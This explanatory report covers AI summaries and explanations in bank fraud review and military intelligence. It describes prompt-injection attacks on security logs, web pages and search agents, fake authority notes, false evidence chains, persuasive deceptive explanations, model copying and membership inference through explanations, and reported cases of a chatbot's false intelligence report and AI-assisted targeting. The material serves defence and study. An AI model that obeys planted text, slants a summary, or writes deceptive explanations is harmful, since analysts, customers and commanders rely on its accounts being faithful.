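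People already hide instructions in text that AI tools will read. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) describes research papers with hidden text meant to sway reviewers' AI tools. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and Acharya (2026) found planted instructions across the web, about 70 per cent of them in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. Models seldom followed them, though smaller models did up to 8 per cent of the time. In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025), hidden text changed the meaning of web page summaries by two open models. Llama 4 Scout was more susceptible than Gemma 9B.

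Security logs are especially exposed because attackers write part of them. When someone probes a server, the log records the web address they requested and the username they tried. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) added text to such fields in artificial logs of attacks. They then asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify each log, summarize it or recommend a response. They tried four kinds of text on 120 malicious logs for each combination of task and defence.

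Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model classify an attack as harmless. False claims of authority, such as a note that seemed to come from an administrator, did so 68 per cent of the time with no defence in place. Summaries were more vulnerable, and text that imitated the end of the log, followed by a verdict, corrupted 96 per cent of them.

| Defence for summaries | Average success of the four attacks | Success of the best attack |
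|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 96% |
| Mark the log fields as untrusted data | 31% | 75% |
| Mark them and filter out suspicious phrases | 19% | 35% |
| Mark them and allow only fixed summary sentences | 16% | 38% |

The averages make the defences look better than they are, because they include attacks that almost never work, and a competent attacker will choose one that does. Against the best attack, the last two defences are about equally good, and each still lets through more than a third of attempts.

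The corrupted summaries rarely described an attack as harmless outright. They omitted it, played it down or stated that no action was needed. Software that searched for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of the corrupted summaries. An analyst would have had trouble spotting them too, since a summary that omits an attack looks like a summary of a day without one.

GPT-4o mini is an old model, so these rates are weak evidence about the best current ones. But *LongPIBench* (2026), which includes a test on email summaries, found the same pattern in other models. Crude attacks succeeded at most 3 per cent of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while false claims of authority succeeded 69 per cent of the time on GPT-4o and 68 per cent on GPT-4.1.

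In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested five models on industrial paperwork, including customs records drawn from shipping manifests. The most robust was a Claude Sonnet model from Anthropic. Attempts to override its instructions never succeeded, and attempts to make it omit information succeeded 5 per cent of the time, but attempts to make it replace true information with false succeeded 45 per cent of the time. Watson and colleagues suggest that a request to correct a figure, unlike an order to abandon the task, looks like ordinary work.

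That 45 per cent may be too high for an attacker who can only tamper with documents. In half the trials, Watson and colleagues added the malicious text to the user's prompt, which an outsider can seldom do. Across all five models and types of attack, adding the text to the prompt succeeded 73.2 per cent of the time, compared with 57.0 per cent for hiding it in the source document.

### False evidence instead of false instructions

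An attacker can manipulate a model's answer without giving the model an instruction. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The models searched the web before answering, and the team added invented material to the top results. An attack succeeded if the model recommended the attacker's product or service.

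| What the team planted | Average success |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 0.3% |
| A false claim in the search preview only | 1.2% |
| Hidden false claims | 2.4% |
| One page that seemed to come from an authority | 14.2% |
| Several pages that seemed to agree independently | 24.8% |
| A false authority, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

Models that almost never followed a hidden instruction often accepted a well-supported false claim. Adding sources that seemed distinct made the attack more effective, but repeating the same source did not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack, while the chain of citations in the last row of the table worked on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, 75 per cent of the time.

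This experiment favoured the attacker because the team guaranteed that the planted pages would appear in the results. But the success rates leave out partial effects. When the citation chain failed to win a recommendation, it still moved 15 per cent of the answers noticeably towards the attacker's claim.

This type of attack undermines the natural defence of telling the model to treat documents as data and never as instructions. A model can follow that rule and still repeat a false statement from the data. People who read the sources themselves may miss it too. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), ten people with experience of language research flagged 14.7 per cent of the planted documents that were written to read naturally, compared with 56.7 and 83.3 per cent of those from two clumsier methods.

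### What the defences achieve

Newer models resist planted instructions much better than older ones. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In one scenario, the attacker's marketing email had to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Across all scenarios, the success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

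A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring when the attacker can keep trying. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 was using a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a large improvement since then. Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and in another test the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent.

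Although no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could still be a little over 2 per cent. These tests also mostly count harmful actions, such as sending a file to a stranger, which software can detect more easily than a slanted sentence. They therefore don't show that Opus 5 would accurately summarise a log or web page that contained a plausible lie.

Chen and colleagues found that a defensive prompt, which told models to scrutinize and cross-check their sources, made false evidence succeed less often but did not stop it entirely. In a separate test on software add-ons, the same Claude model that resisted every attack also rejected a legitimate product in eight of ten cases where nobody had planted anything. A fraud assistant that did the same would make analysts hold many genuine payments.

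A second model may be a better check than having the first one review its own answer. When an attack succeeded, the model that wrote the answer rated the answer's credibility 0.31 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than a separate model that wasn't told about the attack. The separate model's ratings averaged 0.39 for answers from successful attacks and 0.79 for the rest, so it often detected that something was wrong. An attacker who knows about the second model may learn to fool it too.

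How a person asks for the summary may also matter. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* reports that, in its tests, hidden text did not change the output when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

Pandey and Bhujang recommend keeping a record of where each piece of text came from and requiring the model to cite the field behind any verdict of "harmless". For the thief's payment reference, the summary should read "The person who ordered the payment wrote that branch staff had checked it" rather than "Branch staff have checked the payment". The first sentence is true even if the thief is lying, and the analyst can see from it whose claim she would be relying on.

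### Rewriting the explanation

An attacker who can edit the explanation doesn't have to fool any model. Fan and colleagues define an adversarial explanation attack as one in which the attacker leaves the question and the AI's wrong answer alone and changes only how the explanation supports that answer.

They tested this on 205 people from a US university and an online work platform. Each person saw 40 multiple-choice questions in random order, on subjects from mathematics to medicine, each with the AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. A language model wrote all the explanations, with instructions to make the given answer convincing. After each question, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and chose the main reason for their rating.

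In a sample question, the AI says that food stays out of the larynx during swallowing because of the "upward movement of the epiglottis". The explanation compares the epiglottis to a smart lid over the airway and cites a well-known physiology textbook. The epiglottis actually folds down, as a lid would have to. The comparison contradicts the answer it is supposed to support, but a reader reassured by the textbook could easily miss that.

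| Main reason for the rating | Share of wrong answers | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| The person's own knowledge | 19.9% | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Trust or distrust of AI | 14.4% | 4.03 | 3.98 |

People who relied on the explanation trusted wrong answers almost exactly as much as right ones, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. People who relied on their own knowledge trusted wrong answers 1.29 points less than right ones.

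People in general could tell right answers from wrong ones to some degree, since trust across all the ratings was 0.37 points lower for wrong answers. Participants gave their reasons after they had read everything, and someone who spots an error will probably give her own knowledge as the reason. The first row therefore tends to leave out the people who noticed errors. It shows that an explanation gave little help to readers who had nothing else to go on.

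Fan and colleagues measure the success of an attack by the trust miscalibration gap. For a question q and a style of explanation s, it is the average trust in the wrong answer with an adversarial explanation, minus the average trust in the right answer with an honest one:

$$\Delta T(q,s) = \mathbb{E}_u\bigl[T(u,q,e_A(q,s))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_u\bigl[T(u,q,e_B(q))\bigr]$$

T is the rating that user u gives, e_A is the adversarial explanation, and e_B is the honest one. A gap of zero means people trust the wrong answer as much as the right one, and a positive gap means they trust the wrong answer more.

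People trusted wrong answers more than right ones in fields where they expect to rely on facts from an authority, such as biology and medicine (5.10 against 4.76) and business (5.07 against 4.56). They trusted wrong answers less in mathematics and logic (3.95 against 4.98), where readers can follow the argument themselves. They also trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions (3.69 against 4.98), but slightly more on hard questions, which are closer to fraud work.

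### The styles that persuaded most

The explanations varied in type of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. Citations and statistics raised trust most consistently, and a neutral tone usually did better than flattery or sympathy. The two most persuasive combinations, with gaps of 0.91 and 0.86, both used citations and statistics in a neutral tone. Layout made little difference except in mathematics, where visual emphasis helped. Fan and colleagues conclude that the most persuasive adversarial explanations resemble expert communication. This fits the earlier finding that, even without an attacker, plain explanations can increase reliance more than overselling does.

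The ranking of particular combinations is less reliable than the broader findings about citations and tone, which are based on much more data. The four dimensions allow 126 combinations, and the experiment collected 5,659 ratings of wrong answers, or about 45 per combination. With so many combinations and so few ratings of each, some will rank near the top by luck.

The experiment has other limits. It measured what people said about their trust, not what they did. The questions came from an academic test, with nothing at stake, and Fan and colleagues did not recruit professional decision makers. Average trust fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the session, even though three quarters of the AI's answers were wrong. But 4.5 is only just above the middle of the scale, and a bank would soon stop using a system that was wrong that often.

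Participants also never saw a wrong answer without an explanation, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of their trust came from the wording and how much they would have given the AI's answer alone.

### Deceptive explanations and false news

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI labelled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their answer. About half the participants saw only the label, while the others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Roughly half of the labels were wrong.

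A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points respectively. Most of the damage came from the label, but the explanation increased it by more than 40 per cent in both cases.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest this may be because false stories are novel and emotional. A simpler possible reason is that people's first ratings were already more right than wrong, which left honest explanations less to change. The team had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the effect of adding an explanation to a wrong label.

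Some deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning the conclusion would not follow even if the stated reasons were true. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less after an invalid explanation than after a valid one. For true headlines, validity made no detectable difference, so an invalid explanation could still help discredit them.

An intruder's message can also draw an unsupported conclusion from a true fact. Suppose the summary of the transfer says, "The payment is genuine because the new phone was added to the customer's profile yesterday." The analyst can confirm in the bank's records that the phone was added, but this doesn't show that the payment is genuine, because a thief with the customer's password could have added it. Since checking each fact would not expose the deception, the analyst also has to ask whether the fact would be any different if the payment were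 a theft.

### What protects the reader, and whether warnings work

Knowing the answer helps a reader spot a wrong one, but feeling knowledgeable may not. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, people who relied on their own knowledge were much better at telling wrong answers from right ones. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected. An analyst shouldn't assume that her experience will let her notice when a persuasive summary is wrong.

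Fan and colleagues propose several defences, none of which they tested. Software could check every citation and number in an explanation and mark each as verified or unverifiable. This targets the most persuasive kind of evidence, and an intruder can't fake the result if the check runs outside the part of the system he controls. The researchers also suggest plainer templates, explicit statements of uncertainty and warnings in fields where people are easily misled.

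Danry and colleagues told participants about the deception only after the experiment, so their results also don't show whether a warning would have helped. In the earlier bail experiment, a warning about a different problem had little apparent effect on the law students, which is a reason not to expect much from a short warning in small print.

A general warning could make decisions worse even if people heeded it. Suppose the invented bank prints "This explanation may be misleading" on every alert, and analysts become less likely to accept any recommendation, right or wrong, by the same amount δ. If the model is right a share a of the time, the change in their accuracy is

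$$(1-a)\delta - a\delta = (1-2a)\delta$$

The warning helps only if the model is wrong more than half the time. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time, a drop of ten percentage points in acceptance lowers people's accuracy by six points. In an experiment like that of Fan and colleagues, where the AI was right only a quarter of the time, the same warning would raise accuracy by five points and look like a success. Anyone testing a warning has to use a realistic share of wrong answers and count the right answers that people reject because of the warning.

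A warning is more useful if it appears mainly on bad summaries, for example when a number in the text doesn't match the bank's records. A warning can also give the analyst something specific to do. The rewritten alert in the running example includes an instruction to call the customer on a number the bank has held since 2019. But an intruder who can edit the summary can replace that number with his own and answer the call, so the analyst should take the number from the customer's record instead.

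## Do explanations help the people a model is meant to catch?

An attacker can benefit from an honest explanation without tampering with it. An analyst who reads that the invented transfer would have been released if it had come from a familiar phone knows what to ask the customer. But the same explanation can teach a thief to use the victim's own phone next time, perhaps by persuading the victim to install remote-control software. The thief may well see the explanation, because someone who has taken over an account often receives the bank's messages about it too.

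### When a change is worth its cost

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, treat this conflict as a game with two players. The jury publishes a rule f that accepts people (+1) or rejects them (−1). The contestant, who has features x, sees the rule and can change those features to y at a cost c(x, y). The contestant picks the y that gives the highest value of

$$f(y) - c(x,y)$$

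Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected contestant makes a change only if it leads to acceptance and costs less than 2. The jury wants to give each contestant the classification that was correct before they changed anything.

Suppose it costs the thief £500 to get control of the victim's phone, and £3,000 to take over an account that the victim has paid before. Either change would release the £6,000 payment, so he chooses the phone and makes £5,500. Neither would be worthwhile for a £400 payment. Without the explanation, he might guess that the amount was the problem and cut the payment to an ordinary £1,900. He would give up £4,100 and the bank would still hold the payment.

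A person can look better to the model without becoming a better candidate. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their homes, which is closely correlated with success at school. Parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread books, which does nothing for the child. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) counts a change as improvement if the changed feature causes the outcome, and as gaming if it doesn't.

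Suppose a lender approves applicants with £2,000 in savings, because savings help people keep up repayments in a bad month. An applicant with no savings values the loan at £1,000. She can put a friend's money in her account or save her own.

| What the lender checks | Net gain from a friend's money | Net gain from real savings | Her best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance on one day | £1,000 − £20 = £980 | £1,000 − £300 = £700 | Game the rule |
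| Balance over six months | £1,000 − £400 = £600 | £1,000 − £350 = £650 | Save |

The lender can safely publish the second rule, since an applicant who follows it becomes more likely to repay. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) reaches a similar result in a more general model, where people improve if that is easy enough and otherwise manipulate their features. A thief can't make a similar improvement, because the payment is theft whichever phone he uses. The kind of advice that helps a borrower improve can therefore only help a thief evade the model.

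A bank can respond by tightening its rule, but Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, show that this helps the institution and harms the people it judges. After the thieves in the earlier example switched phones, the group with a new payee, a known phone and an unusual amount contained 915 thefts and 700 genuine payments. If the bank held that whole group to stop the thefts, it would also hold the 700 payments from honest customers.

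The basic model assumes that people know the rule perfectly. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) notes that real people sometimes work to change a feature in the wrong direction. An explanation corrects such mistakes for both honest and dishonest people.

### Copying the model

A thief who plans many attacks would do better to copy the model, because he could then test payments on the copy without alerting the bank. Some explanations make copying very easy. A linear model's score is a weighted sum of the features, and the gradient of that score is the list of weights, so a single gradient explanation reveals the whole model, as Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*.

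They also proved a result for neural networks with one hidden layer. Such a network is linear within each of many regions, and its gradient jumps at the border between two regions. The copier searches along a line for these jumps. Each jump reveals the weights of one hidden unit except for their sign, which the copier works out with further queries. For h hidden units and d input features, this method takes on the order of h log h queries, while copying the network from its outputs alone takes at least on the order of dh.

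In experiments, a copy of a small image network reached 95 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only outputs. Copying two larger networks took about a tenth as many queries with gradients as with outputs alone. Smoothing the gradients, a defence that steadies explanations against tampering, did practically nothing to keep the model secret.

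Few banks would give anyone raw gradients, but a bank might well send customers counterfactuals, which later attacks have used. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one, a copy of an income model built with 1,000 queries agreed with the original about 93 per cent of the time. In another, researchers recovered decision trees exactly.

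Feature attributions seem to help copiers less. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed an earlier attack that used LIME and SHAP explanations to plan its queries. Across six datasets and five types of model, choosing which features to change by their rank in the explanation was no better overall than choosing at random. LIME also sorts each number into a range, such as £500 to £2,000, and knowing the edges of these ranges improved a copy's agreement with its original by up to 41 percentage points. But LIME's default edges are the quartiles of the data it was set up with, so attackers can estimate them from similar data of their own. Magara and colleagues' own attack, which used no explanations, beat the earlier one by 7.0 points on models with continuous features.

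Withholding LIME's ranges would therefore not have stopped a well-equipped attacker like this one, who had similar data, knew the type of model, and saw the probability behind each decision. A thief at the invented bank sees only whether a payment goes through. He also doesn't need a copy of the model if one counterfactual shows him a way past it.

### Finding out whose records trained the model

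Explanations can also expose the people in the training data by helping an attacker work out whether a person's record was in the training set, which is called membership inference. If a bank trains a model only on accounts it has investigated, anyone who finds a person's record was in the training set learns that the bank investigated that person.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, exploit a side effect of training, which tends to push the boundary between two decisions away from the training records. Near such a record, small changes barely affect the output, so the entries in a gradient explanation are small and vary little. The attacker guesses that a record was in the training set if

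$$\sum_i (\phi_i - \bar{\phi})^2 \le \tau$$

Here φᵢ is the explanation's entry for feature i, and φ̄ is the average entry. The attacker can choose the threshold τ by training similar models on his own data.

Half the records in each test came from the training set, so random guesses about which ones did would be right 50 per cent of the time. The attack did better than that on shopping records and Texas hospital stays, but not on census records or diabetic patients' records. The difference probably comes from overfitting, or learning the training records too closely. The Texas model was right on 98 per cent of its training records and only 52 per cent of new ones, while the census model scored 85 per cent on both. A bank can check its own model for such a gap before it releases explanations.

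Smoothing, which had failed to protect the model, did protect the training records, since the attack on smoothed gradients did no better than guessing. Explanations that showed the most influential training records were much riskier. Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost all of some datasets by requesting enough of these explanations. Unusual records tend to have more influence, so minorities were at particular risk. A bank that shows similar past cases should therefore not show them to anyone outside the bank.

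Attacks have since become stronger. Oksuz and colleagues describe one on image models that identified between 2.2 and 3.7 per cent of training records while wrongly flagging only one in 1,000 of the records not used in training. Part of its success came from a better procedure rather than from the explanations. Oksuz and colleagues also report that counterfactuals raised the accuracy of another attack, on brain-wave recordings, from 58 to 77 per cent.

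Defences have improved as well. In tests of *DeepLeak* (2026), clipping, masking and adding noise to explanations reduced leakage by 46.5 to 95 per cent, while usefulness fell by at most 3.3 per cent on average. *TIER* (2026), which instead changes how the model learns, made attacks less successful across seven explanation methods while largely preserving the explanations' quality.

Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. This gives a formal guarantee to the people in the training set, but it doesn't protect the customer whose payment the bank is explaining. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, attackers learned how a commercial service's Shapley values related to its inputs, then reconstructed other people's private data from the explanations of those people's results. A bank should therefore guard its stored decision summaries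 as carefully as the account records behind them.

### The case against secrecy

But if a bank tells customers nothing, the ones it wrongly suspects can't correct its mistakes. In the case of the repaired phone that the bank's system listed as new, only the customer could easily spot the error. If the bank tells her only that it can't process the payment, she has no reason to mention the repair.

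Secrecy also protects the bank less than it seems to. Hardt and colleagues call it "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can learn a rule by watching its decisions. After the bank holds the first payment, a thief with several stolen accounts could change one feature at a time. Changing the phone or the payee works and changing the amount doesn't, so he would fail at most once more before a payment went through. A real model has hundreds of features, and he may lose an account with each failure, so secrecy can still delay him. But an honest customer usually has only one account and can't experiment this way.

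Some features are safe to disclose because faking them is hard or defeats the adversary's purpose. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spammer whose message links to malware. He could remove the link to get past a filter, but the message would then be useless to him. A thief gains little from learning that the bank is suspicious of new payees, because he has to send the money to an account he can take it from. He gains much more from learning that the bank is suspicious of the phone, which is easier to fake.

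The bank could therefore give the customer the counterfactual about the payee and show the one about the phone only to the analyst. The explanation she receives would be true but incomplete, and it wouldn't prompt her to mention the repair. The analyst can make up for this by calling the old number and asking which phone she used, which doesn't reveal the withheld counterfactual. Hardt and colleagues accept that some classifiers may need secrecy to work well, and fraud models that rely on easily faked signals are probably among them.

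### Different explanations for different readers

The analyst, the auditor and the customer don't need the same explanation. Oksuz and colleagues argue that no method is inherently fit for outsiders or only for insiders, since the risk depends on what the recipient can do with it. At the invented bank, a reasonable division would be:

| Reader | What the bank shows | What it holds back |
|---|---|---|
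| Analyst | The records, both counterfactuals and the score's track record | Data about other customers that the case doesn't require |
| Auditor | The model, its settings and the log of real decisions | Very little, subject to a duty of confidentiality |
| Customer | The hold, the general reason for it, and how to confirm or challenge it | The threshold, the effect of a known phone, and any investigation |

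British payment rules show that a useful reason may need little detail. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) explains that, from 30 October 2024, a bank can delay a payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. Under the UK government's *Draft SI The Payment Services Amendment Regulations 2024*, the bank must tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it, and anything the payer needs to do. The bank could tell the payer, "We think someone else may have ordered this payment," which would give an honest customer a reason to respond without telling a thief how to avoid the next hold.

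### The ban on tipping off

In money-laundering cases, explaining a decision to the customer can be a crime. A British bank that suspects laundering files a suspicious activity report with the authorities. According to the Law Society's *Tipping off and prejudicing an investigation*, people in regulated businesses commit an offence if they tell someone about such a report when they know or suspect that this is likely to prejudice an investigation. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

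The Court of Appeal's *R v William Osmond* (2026) shows how the rule works. In June 2018 the Serious Fraud Office telephoned William Osmond, a solicitor, about £4 million that a client had put towards a house in Mayfair. Osmond called the client the next day, and within a week flew to Malta to discuss it with him. A court later convicted Osmond of tipping off and of forging a letter he gave the investigators, and gave him a suspended nine-month sentence. His lawyers argued that the wider investigation was already well known, but the trial judge held that the client had not known about the inquiry into the house. In July 2026 the Court of Appeal refused Osmond leave to appeal. It explained that the disclosure must have been likely to cause harm when he made it, but prosecutors don't have to prove that it did.

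Clifford Chance's *Court of Appeal dismisses first tipping off challenge* (2026) reports what it calls the first publicised challenge to a tipping-off conviction. The case didn't involve AI, but the same offence applies to bank staff. If the model had flagged the payee's account as a likely mule account and the bank had reported it, the analyst would need to know that. She could commit an offence by telling the payee, so her summary should mark what she must not repeat.

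Article 73 of the European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, forbids banks to tell customers that they are assessing a transaction as suspicious or have reported it. Banks may tell supervisors and, under certain conditions, other companies in the same group or another bank involved in the same transaction. Article 76 lets banks use AI to decide whether to keep a customer, provided a person has a meaningful part in the decision. The customer can ask for an explanation of the decision and challenge it, unless the decision concerns a suspicion report.

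That exception creates a problem, because withholding reasons can also tip someone off. If a bank gives detailed reasons for closing most accounts and none for closing a few, the customers who get no reasons may guess that it has reported them. The bank can reduce this risk by sending the same brief explanation in every case, but then honest customers get less help than the bank could safely have given them.

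## What has gone wrong when AI summaries reached military commanders?

A military commander may read an AI's conclusion in what looks like an ordinary intelligence report, with no sign of how the AI reached it, whereas a fraud analyst knows that her alert came from a model. In spring 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. A few weeks earlier, a US missile had hit an Iranian school that a military agency had labelled a military target. People still disagree about whether AI contributed to that strike.

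### A chatbot and a ship's manifest

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the US military during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026) relays CNN's account of how the false report originated. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which went to military officials.

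Four people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered that a chatbot had produced the claim, and called the operation off. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

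CNN's sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that it is also unclear how officials found the error. Nobody has reported enemy deception, though an enemy might produce the same result by planting a false manifest.

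### What each step removed

The report is not public, but a hypothetical example about a cargo can show how a guess might be presented as fact by the time it reaches a commander.

| Stage | What it says | What its reader can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | "40 vacuum pumps" | Nothing yet |
| Chatbot's answer | "Some uranium enrichment plants use pumps like these, so the cargo may belong to a nuclear weapons programme" | Which parts came from the manifest, an intercept or a website |
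| Intelligence report | "The vessel is transporting components of a nuclear weapons programme" | The pumps, the word "may", and the chatbot |

Readers who see only the last sentence don't know to ask an engineer what else "40 vacuum pumps" could be used for. Classified sources make this worse, because few readers are allowed to see the intercepts themselves.

Sources and doubts could drop out of intelligence reports long before chatbots existed. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from or to brief others on the uncertainty. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see where the data came from. Standard expressions of probability, such as "likely", don't solve this, because writers can use them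 only to convey doubts they still have.

Officials learned of the chatbot's role only when they investigated, so the report evidently hadn't made it clear. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers of such a product would assume that a trained analyst had weighed the evidence. The second use of AI added no evidence about the cargo, so if the chatbot's answer had a 60 per cent chance of being right, the finished report did too.

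The claim also needed strong evidence because such cargoes are rare. As with security alerts, even a very accurate chatbot could flag more ships wrongly than correctly. One of CNN's sources said the intelligence community had made other such errors since AI tools spread through the government.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) places the school inside the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base. The building once belonged to the base, but the Iranians fenced it off and turned it into a school more than a decade before the strike.

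By March, US investigators had preliminarily concluded that the United States was responsible for the strike on a school in Iran. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, which carries New York Times reporting, says that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, wrongly labeled the school a military target in the information it passed to Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

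The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, which found that an analyst had flagged the change in 2019 using a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

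Outdated images alone can't explain the strike. The Decoder reports that the imagery behind it was seven years old, but the building had already been a school for some time when that imagery was taken. Images that the New York Times reviewed show public entrances, a sports field and brightly painted walls where there had once been watchtowers. Former officials and others familiar with the operation told Semafor that analysts missed these changes or never entered them in the databases, Newser reports.

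Several people had a chance to catch the mistake. The New York Times (2026) reports that many officers would have been responsible for verifying the data, and the Los Angeles Times found that the military had reviewed the building more than once. Repeated reviews are valuable only if the reviewers can make different mistakes. If each of n reviewers has a chance p of missing an error, and their mistakes are independent, then

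$$P(\text{everyone misses it}) = p^n$$

If four reviewers each miss half of such errors independently, an error gets past all of them one time in 16. But if all four rely on the same database entry, the later reviews catch almost nothing that the first one missed, and the error survives nearly half the time. A commander who hears that four people checked a target needs to know whether they used separate sources.

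Early reports gave different death tolls. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths in March, and Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reported at least 165. Iranian state media settled on 168. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, later spent months checking identities and named 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. It puts the total between 157 and 168, so 175 is probably too high.

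In July 2026 Associated Press reported that Central Command was still reviewing the findings and that the Pentagon had not published them. Much of what the public knows about the investigation therefore comes from unnamed officials. The week before the Associated Press story, President Trump said he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think the United States was to blame. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the preliminary findings already show a violation of the laws of war and not "a blameless mistake". Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official, told Associated Press that the military's lists of protected sites were known to be out of date, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had stopped Bryant's office from updating them.

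### What part Maven played

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines military intelligence and helps commanders choose and manage targets. During the Iran war, it included Anthropic's Claude. According to The Decoder, the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Keating, citing Bloomberg, writes that US forces struck 1,000 targets that day and that Maven made this possible.

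Neither account establishes that Maven or Claude recommended the school. When reporters asked whether AI had a role, Central Command declined to comment because of the investigation. Semafor's sources blame people throughout the targeting process, not an algorithm. The known facts support them on where the error began, since the wrong label came from the Defense Intelligence Agency's data and the missing note was a failure to share information.

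Maven could still have played a role in what happened next. If the system repeated the label, its new recommendation to a commander could have included a judgement that was many years old. Its speed may also have left people less time to check each target. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days, and that oversight of lethal decisions was underfunded. These are reasons to investigate Maven's role, but they are not evidence that it caused the strike.

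According to Keating, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that Palantir had since made upgrades meant to have Maven review the underlying intelligence again before it recommends a target. This could expose an entry that is old or conflicts with another source. But reviewing the same database again would have produced the same wrong label for the school. The upgrade could have prevented the strike only if it let Maven find the 2019 note or newer evidence, such as a current image.

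### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known earlier dispute over AI in targeting concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. Yuval Abraham described it in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated how likely Gaza's residents were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and early in the war marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

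According to Keating, the magazine's main charge is that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system, although it was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. A 10 per cent error rate across all 37,000 people would mean about 3,700 mistakes. One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

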